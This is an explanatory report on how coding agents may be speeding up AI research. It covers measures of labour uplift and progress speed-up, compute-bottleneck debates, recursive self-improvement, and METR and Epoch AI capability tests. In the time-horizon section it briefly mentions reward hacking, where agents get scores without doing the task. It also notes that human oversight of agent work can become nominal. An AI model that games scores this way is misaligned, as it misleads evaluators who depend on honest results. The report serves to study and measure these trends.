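# Coding agents and the acceleration of AI research: the evidence and what to monitor

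## How AI models are developed and where coding agents fit in

A coding agent is an AI model that uses software tools to write, run and correct code over many steps, towards a goal stated in ordinary language. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Programmers in many industries use coding agents, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now delegate to them a growing share of the work of building the next AI models. Better models make better agents, so AI development could begin to speed itself up. Estimates of how far this has happened vary widely, depending on what people measure.

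### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and most of the work of developing one is setting them well. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of words of text and code and predicts what comes next at each point. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions slightly. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the approaches that scored well more likely. Both stages depend on training infrastructure, which consists of clusters of thousands of chips and the software that splits one job across them, feeds them data, saves intermediate versions of the model and restarts the job when a chip fails.

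The lowest layer of that infrastructure consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A training run calls the same few kernels over and over, so a kernel that wastes less of the chip's time makes the whole run cheaper. Writing efficient kernels takes skill. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a test task from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which a programmer must write custom kernels for trading software without changing what the software does. The task takes people about eight hours.

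Most ideas for improving a model fail, and a full training run is too expensive to risk on an untested one. Researchers therefore test ideas on smaller models or in shorter runs. The computing power they use for these tests is called experiment compute. It doesn't include the computing power the company uses for final training runs and for serving users, but all of these draw on the same limited supply of chips, so researchers may have to wait to test even promising ideas.

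### The six phases of AI research

People in the field use "AI research", or "AI R&D", to cover ideas, experiments, engineering, training runs and evaluation. Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a standard catalogue of about a thousand American occupations. Its closest entry to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything the researcher does. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, offers a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI used this list to sort its own agents' work in September 2026.

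Suppose a researcher has a new recipe for reinforcement learning that might make a model better at mathematics. Somebody first has to decide whether the idea is worth the chips and people's time. The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing which small model to use, what to compare it with, and what result would count as a success. To build the experiment, the team writes the code and assembles a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

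The team then runs it. One of Epoch AI's subcategories is monitoring runs, which means watching them in progress and fixing problems as they emerge. If the scores collapse, someone must find out whether the cause is the data, the code or a faulty chip, and perhaps go back to a saved version. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that large training runs are particularly hard to monitor and require rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions.

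In the analysis phase, the researcher checks whether the recipe really raised the model's ability or whether the result has another explanation, such as a bug in the grader. In the last phase, communication, the researcher writes a memo with the main findings and a research lead reads it. The work then returns to the first phase with a larger decision, whether to scale the recipe up for the company's main model. Epoch AI tried to break such decisions down especially finely because they require what researchers call "taste," and people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

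These phases take very unequal amounts of time. The eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Hypotheses came quickly, but Epoch AI found that implementation was slow. A tool that only writes and debugs code therefore takes over a slow part of the loop, but other parts, such as waiting for a run to finish, stay slow.

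Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective. A deeper weakness, which Epoch AI also acknowledges, is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising results if they can share them another way, and they might make progress in ways the list doesn't include.

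### A session with a coding agent

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that lets the model open files, run commands and read the output. In the mathematics example, the researcher might ask it to compare the new recipe with the old one on a small model and report the difference. The agent searches the company's code for the existing training script, writes a modified version and starts a brief trial. When the trial crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes a few lines and tries again until the trial works. It then submits the full job to the cluster, checks the logs while the job runs, graphs the results and writes a short summary. The researcher reads the summary, perhaps notices that the two runs used different amounts of data, and asks the agent to fix the problem.

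OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and agents that start other agents to do parts of a job.

The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected automation to start with coding. They judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would range from better assistants to autonomous agents. Automation did start with coding, partly because a machine can check much of the result. It can detect whether a program crashes or fails a test, and measure whether a kernel gives the right numbers and how quickly it runs. Reinforcement learning needs scores that can be computed quickly and easily, and millions of programming exercises can supply them. The same feedback helps the agent during a session, since error messages indicate what to change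 next. There is no comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth doing. That may take months to learn, and experts may still disagree about it then.

AI companies are also the first users of their own coding models. The people who train these models write code for a living, so they notice a failure the same day, know what a good answer would have looked like and can turn the failure into a new training exercise. The companies can then sell the tools they build for themselves. They have no such direct feedback in a field like hospital nursing, where their staff don't do the work.

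### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than coding agents. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

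This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Good's version begins with a machine that already outdoes its makers, but the loop in this wider sense can begin earlier, with systems that do only part of the work. Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI research is fully automated. Some companies use the term more narrowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable. Much of the public argument about whether recursive self-improvement has begun arises because people use different definitions.

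Coding agents are a first step towards the loop because they do real work on their successors, though only in bounded pieces. People choose the goal, divide it into tasks and judge the results. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This holds even for the "automated research intern" that the company said it had achieved by then, a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

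That boundary can move. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. They also expect people's share of the work to shift towards verifying that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. But researchers who no longer write the code may lose the close knowledge of it that they need to spot mistakes, and if they approve results without understanding them, they have only nominal control over the research.

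Some people doubt that the self-improvement loop deserves the attention it gets. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Talk of self-improvement makes the companies that sell agents look good, but whether agents speed up research is an empirical question that the companies' motives don't settle.

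### Three measures of speed

A claim that AI makes AI research "several times faster" can refer to any of at least three quantities, and the largest tends to be the one in headlines.

Task speed-up is how many times faster one kind of task goes with AI than without it. If a kernel that took eight hours now takes two, the task speed-up is four. It is a poor guide to the gain over a whole working day, as METR (2026) shows with a small example. An engineer spends eight hours on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, a task speed-up of two, but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, so by that measure the engineer is a third more productive. But the engineer will more likely fill the day by making eight code changes instead of four, along with the four documents. That work would have taken twelve hours without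 AI, so by this measure the gain is 50 per cent. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra code can substitute for extra documents. It is 41 per cent under the simple formula METR uses for illustration.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to think and work without AI to match what they get done with it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives essentially this definition, with the AI systems publicly available in January 2023 as the baseline. Labour uplift covers the whole job, including thinking and meetings, but not the supply of chips, so it does not measure the third quantity, progress speed-up, which is the present rate of improvement in AI capabilities divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research.

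Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, offers a calculation that runs through all three. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers spend half their time on code, as they did before, and that AI helps with nothing else. On a standard economic model, labour uplift is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8. For the last step Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

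progress speed-up ≈ (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

Eight times as much code is equivalent to 2.8 times as much labour, which speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8 if compute is held fixed.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Agents may write more verbose code than people do, or code that nobody much needed, and Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is closer to 2.5. The exponents are also guesses. They imply that doubling progress requires a labour uplift of about 3.5, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a figure of about eight, based on an interpretation of another group's model. The ordering is more certain than the values. The factor shrinks at each step as long as agents help much more with code than with everything else and compute matters at all.

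Reports often confuse these three quantities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work. OpenAI had counted how long the agents ran, which measures effort rather than any of the three quantities. Staff surveys can also be unclear about what they measure. In March 2026 the median respondent at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in output, but Redwood Research objected that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and matched no particular notion of uplift. Progress speed-up is the hardest of the three to observe, though METR has put it at a factor of roughly two for Anthropic on well-defined tasks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

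Progress speed-up matters most directly for safety and policy because it determines how much time safety researchers and governments have to prepare for the next level of capability. A rule triggered by task speed-up may therefore take effect years too early, while one triggered only when progress doubles may, on Kwa's figures, not take effect until agents do more than 90% of the coding.

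## How faster coding could translate into faster AI progress

Faster coding raises labour uplift, which speeds up the search for better methods and, in turn, AI progress. A hypothetical company can illustrate how much of the gain is lost at each step. Its researchers spend 40 per cent of their working time on code and 60 per cent on other work, such as choosing ideas, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. The company adopts coding agents that make the coding ten times faster but help with nothing else.

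### From faster coding to labour uplift

Computer engineers know the first step as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. When one part of a job speeds up, the rest still takes as long as before. If *c* is the share of time that the part used to take and *s* is its speed-up, then

labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

At the invented company, coding takes four hours of a ten-hour day. Coding agents cut that to 24 minutes but leave the other six hours unchanged, so the same work now takes 6.4 hours, a labour uplift of 1.56. Better coding agents would add little, because even if coding took no time, the other six hours would limit the uplift to 1.67.

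Amdahl's law assumes that researchers go on doing the same mix of tasks, but cheaper code would probably lead them to write more of it. Kwa allows for this with a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and as σ rises they replace each other more easily. Labour uplift is then

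[*c* × *s*^(σ−1) + (1 − *c*)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. For the invented company, the uplift is 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and approaches 2.5 as σ approaches 1.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor is evidence against the strict version of the law. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and kept their tasks in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, however fast the agents were. Kwa calculates that at σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would mean that coding had become about 114 times faster and that researchers now spent only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. After Kwa's rough adjustment for verbose code, the rise is still 4.4 times. A larger worry is that researchers may write code because it has become fun or easy, in which case the amount of extra code is a poor guide to its value.

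The uplift can also be smaller than Amdahl's law predicts, because agents also create work. If checking their code adds an hour to the hypothetical company's day, what used to be a day's work takes 7.4 hours and the uplift drops to 1.35.

### From labour uplift to faster progress

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, which with equal weights is

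research output = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Research output here means the rate at which the company finds compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. If labour and experiment compute both double, research output doubles. If only one of them doubles, output rises by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2. The hypothetical company's number of chips hasn't changed, so a labour uplift of 1.56 raises its research output by a factor of 1.25, the square root of 1.56.

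Nobody has measured the weights well, though Kwa uses similar ones in a formula borrowed from Greenblatt. Holding experiment compute fixed may also overstate the gain, because the agents need chips to run. If the company diverted a fifth of its experiment compute to them, research output would rise by only 12%.

Methods are only one source of progress, since companies also train each new model with more compute. Researchers often combine the two into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, put software progress in AI at about three to four times a year, and Kwa has compute tripling every year. Suppose that both triple. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, with half of the growth, measured in doublings, coming from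 each source. If agents help the invented company find methods 1.25 times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, the progress speed-up is

0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.13

An improvement that used to take twelve months now takes a little under eleven.

The answer depends far more on how widely the agents help than on how fast they code:

| Effect of the agents | Labour uplift | Research output | Progress speed-up |
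|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 10 times faster, fixed mix of tasks | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Coding takes no time, fixed mix of tasks | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| Coding 10 times faster, mix adjusts (σ = 1) | 2.51 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| All research work 10 times faster | 10 | 3.16 | 2.08 |

### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the twofold speed-up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to calculate how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be if AI were the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

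If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace of AI progress requires all of the extra progress to come from better methods. If methods previously supplied half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain. Under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, labour uplift must be the square of this multiple, or between 4 and 9.

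Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. Before agents contributed much, companies kept up by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, but the human workforce still grows at roughly the old pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at double its former rate. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report.

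An uplift of 10 is more than a researcher would usually gain from nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends on the measured speed-up, and squaring magnifies any error in it. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If methods previously supplied half of the growth, the labour uplift needed to explain those figures ranges from 1.4 to 23, even before any allowance for diminishing returns. The result also depends on the form of the model. Kwa's figure of 3.5 for a doubling is lower largely because its formula applies the labour exponent directly to progress and has no separate term for growth in training compute. With that term added, the same exponent requires an uplift of 7.4.

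If Cotra's range is right, faster coding can't explain all of the speed-up. At the invented company, a fixed mix of tasks caps labour uplift at 1.67. Even with σ = 1, coding would have to become 32 times faster to produce an uplift of 4, and more than 240 times faster for an uplift of 9. Either agents are also helping with a good deal of the other work, such as designing experiments and analysing results, or something besides AI is causing much of the speed-up, or research output responds to labour more strongly than the equal-weight function allows.

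### The compute-bottleneck objection

The Cobb-Douglas function implies that, with compute fixed, enough extra labour can raise research output to any level. This may be false, and many people who work on AI find it hard to believe because they learn what works by running experiments. When Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up AI progress. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

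Economists express the objection with a more general production function, in which the elasticity of substitution can take any constant value. With equal weights it is

research output = [0.5 × labour^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × compute^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits output. If σ is 0.5 and labour becomes ten times as productive, research output rises by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, and more labour cannot raise that factor above 2.

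The choice of function hardly matters for small gains. The invented company's uplift of 1.56 raises research output by a factor of 1.22 at σ = 0.5 and 1.25 at σ = 1. But the choice matters a great deal for Cotra's argument. If methods have to arrive three times as fast, labour uplift must be 9 under Cobb-Douglas and about 26 at σ = 0.7, while no uplift would be enough at σ = 0.5. With these weights, anyone who accepts a doubling of progress due to AI therefore has to reject an elasticity as low as 0.5.

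Erdil and Barnett make the best-known case for a low elasticity. They think that if researcher effort were the only input, AI systems improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips would be about as likely as not to set off runaway progress. But they argue that experiments are also essential, noting that of the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. They know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, runaway progress would end before software became ten times more efficient. They also note that programming libraries and early AI tools had automated much of the coding in research without any dramatic acceleration. METR has measured an acceleration since they made that last argument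 in 2025, which weakens it, but they had already conceded that all this evidence was of low quality.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, companies buy more of it per employee, and a larger increase means that compute and employees can replace each other more easily. Using total research compute, they got an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute is associated with a sixfold rise in compute per employee, which makes compute and employees easy substitutes.

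Whitfill and Wu then tried defining the second input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which they measured by dividing research compute by training compute. This may be the input that matters, because as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

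The data aren't good enough to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, so their estimates are based on human labour.

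Critics of the objection doubt that such estimates apply to AI agents. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), notes that in studies of the wider economy the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while full automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Those studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI may supply workers who think faster or better. Over longer periods companies can reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and Davidson expects AI systems to do that quickly.

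Davidson's most persuasive argument is that the low elasticity estimates imply too low a ceiling on the pace of software progress. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 means that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could at most double the present pace. At about 0.7, the ceiling is five or six times the present pace. Davidson thinks any ceiling below ten times is implausible, given how much such researchers could do to design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of the software. This is a judgement, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling is low. Davidson's own range for the elasticity is roughly 0.83 to 1. Even at 0.83, a tenfold increase in labour would raise research output by a factor of 2.8, so on this view compute limits progress only mildly at first and seriously only much later.

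Greenblatt, commenting on a discussion copy of the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, questions the equal weights instead. In a world with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual, someone could use the same formula and weights to show that extra researchers would barely help. That conclusion would be absurd, because today's companies already move far faster than that lone researcher could. The ceiling therefore depends on how scarce labour is at the start, and labour may well be scarce now. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while human labour at the frontier has grown by three or four. If labour's weight is 0.8 instead of 0.5, tenfold labour raises output by a factor of 3.6 even at σ = 0.5, which is more than under the equal-weight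 Cobb-Douglas function. The weights matter as much as the elasticity, but people debating bottlenecks have discussed them much less.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment, so software progress can relieve the compute shortage that is supposed to stop it. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers must test ideas at close to full scale, because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate value such as 0.7, because the research workforce was growing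 quickly over the same years and could have partly compensated for the drop in experiments.

### When progress feeds on itself

A 1.13-fold or even twofold speed-up in AI progress could be a one-time increase to a faster but steady pace. For progress to keep accelerating without more hardware, each improvement has to bring on the next one sooner. According to a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, this requires each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done on AI software so far) to yield more than one doubling of software efficiency.

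If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the systems' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, the next doubling takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative effort is *r*. At *r* = 2, if one doubling of efficiency takes 6 months, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months. At *r* = 0.5, three successive doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

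Compute bottlenecks make the condition harder to meet. Whitfill and Wu describe software progress with the equation

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is the combined input of labour and experiment compute, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the difficulty of finding more, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. In these terms *r* is λ/(1 − φ). If labour and compute substitute easily (σ above 1), runaway progress requires *r* above 1. Under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, a gain in labour alone counts for half as much, so *r* must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1, which means that ideas become easier to find so quickly that even a constant number of human researchers would set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

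These conditions assume a fixed supply of experiments. If better algorithms proportionally reduce the compute each experiment needs, both inputs grow together and the requirement falls back to *r* above 1, whatever the elasticity. This question therefore also depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Before METR's measurement, Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without new hardware.

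The condition also assumes that AI systems can do all the work of AI research. In April, Cotra (2026) judged in *Six milestones for AI automation* that they could not. Cotra thought research would probably stop within weeks if agents replaced every human researcher and engineer at an AI company. While people remain essential, doubling the number of agents does not double research labour, because the human part of the work becomes the constraint, as in Amdahl's law. Agents can still take over more tasks with each new model, so acceleration may build on itself for a time before full automation. During that period, it would depend on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks, which *r* does not describe. Forethought estimates that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The condition does not affect this initial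 jump, but it determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

Companies can also add more chips. With the exponents Kwa borrows, tripling compute every year raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year, even if labour uplift stays constant. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even where software improvement alone would fade. In that case, the pace would depend on how quickly companies can build and power data centres.

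### What to measure

Estimating labour uplift from faster coding requires missing data on how researchers divide their time and how that division changes as agents improve. Kwa prefers changes in code output to changes in coding speed as a guide to uplift, because output also reflects how much time researchers choose to spend on code. Output is useful only after adjusting for padded or unnecessary code. Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' time with software, which would also show whether checking agents' work reduces the gain.

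Resolving the dispute over bottlenecks requires actual figures for research compute instead of the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how companies divide compute among its uses, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their research spending goes to capital instead of staff. With several years of these figures and the prices of chips and labour, economists could re-estimate the elasticity for a period when agents did much of the work.

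Companies could also record how small an experiment can be and still predict full-scale results. Whitfill and Wu model this as a fixed multiplier, so that if experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier does not affect their conditions for an explosion. But if agents keep making smaller experiments informative, the multiplier will grow, and compute will limit progress less than past data suggest.

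Researchers have to separate progress due to more training compute from progress due to better methods, since a larger cluster and a research breakthrough can raise benchmark scores in the same way. To estimate *r*, they would also need to know how much human labour, AI labour and experiment compute went into each doubling of software efficiency. The time between doublings is not enough, since it can shrink just because a company bought more chips.

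## Tests of what agents can do on research tasks by themselves

Anyone with access to a model can give it a research task and grade the result, whereas few people outside an AI company can see how it divides its chips or its researchers' time. These tests measure an agent working alone, usually on a task written for the test. They can show what work agents might take over before any company has reorganised to let them do it.

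### The first research benchmarks

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The best agent at launch did well enough for a medal in about 17 per cent of them. A month later METR published RE-Bench, seven open-ended engineering tasks such as speeding up a kernel, and compared agents with more than 60 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. For PaperBench, in April 2025, OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21 per cent of the marks.

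Those launch scores come from models released in 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. METR has since put RE-Bench's tasks into a larger suite, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described as nearly saturated by March 2026. The best models succeeded at so many of the tasks that the suite was barely useful for comparing them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

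Benchmark scores have no common unit, so a rise from 20 to 40 per cent on one test may be a larger step than a rise from 40 to 90 per cent on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

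METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

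The agent then attempts each task six times, which makes about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking, and correct the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

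where *t* is the task's length in human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half whatever the value of β.

A hypothetical agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50 per cent at two-hour tasks and 20 per cent at eight-hour tasks. A curve with β = 1 and *h* = 2 hours passes through all three points, so the agent's horizon is two hours. Its 80 per cent horizon, which METR also reports, is 30 minutes. The same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, partly because it would need many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

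Actual results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. METR says it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work unattended, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer than for somebody who already knows the project.

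### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR's suite had too few hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and for many of those METR had estimated how long a human would take instead of measuring it. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

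The shortage affected later assessments. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) says in its summary that this judgement rested mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It is close to real AI research, but one task is a narrow basis for comparing two models. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

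METR published results from a new set of harder tasks on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold each year. The one-hour and 27-hour figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The pace is very fast either way, but it depends somewhat on which models and tasks are included.

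A forecast Cotra made in January makes the 27-hour figure less surprising. Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The original forecast was about right, though the comparison is loose because METR measured the 27 hours on different tasks.

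Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people, and the models usually matched or beat them on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The result is in some ways more informative than the horizon because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve or on converting success rates into hours. But it applies only to people who were new to the tasks and to work that a program can score.

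### Tasks that need judgement

AI research also includes decisions that no program can score, such as which question to study next. Progress on tasks that a program can score may not carry over to these decisions, so METR added tasks that require judgement.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is some distance from AI research, but AI researchers also need to tell good arguments from bad ones when no experiment can settle the matter.

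The result on test design is less clear than "none useful" suggests. In the same article, METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with "none useful" only if METR's bar is lower than the point at which its researchers would use a design. In any case, the best designs seem close to usable, and models have improved a good deal in a year. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

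It is unclear how fast that improvement is. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every submission, which limits how many METR can grade, and there is no obvious way to convert a level such as "borderline" into hours. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long worked on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

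### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, from designing charts to planning research projects, rather than on artificial tasks. Each task has a rubric listing what good work must contain, and the models face the same standard as employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65 per cent.

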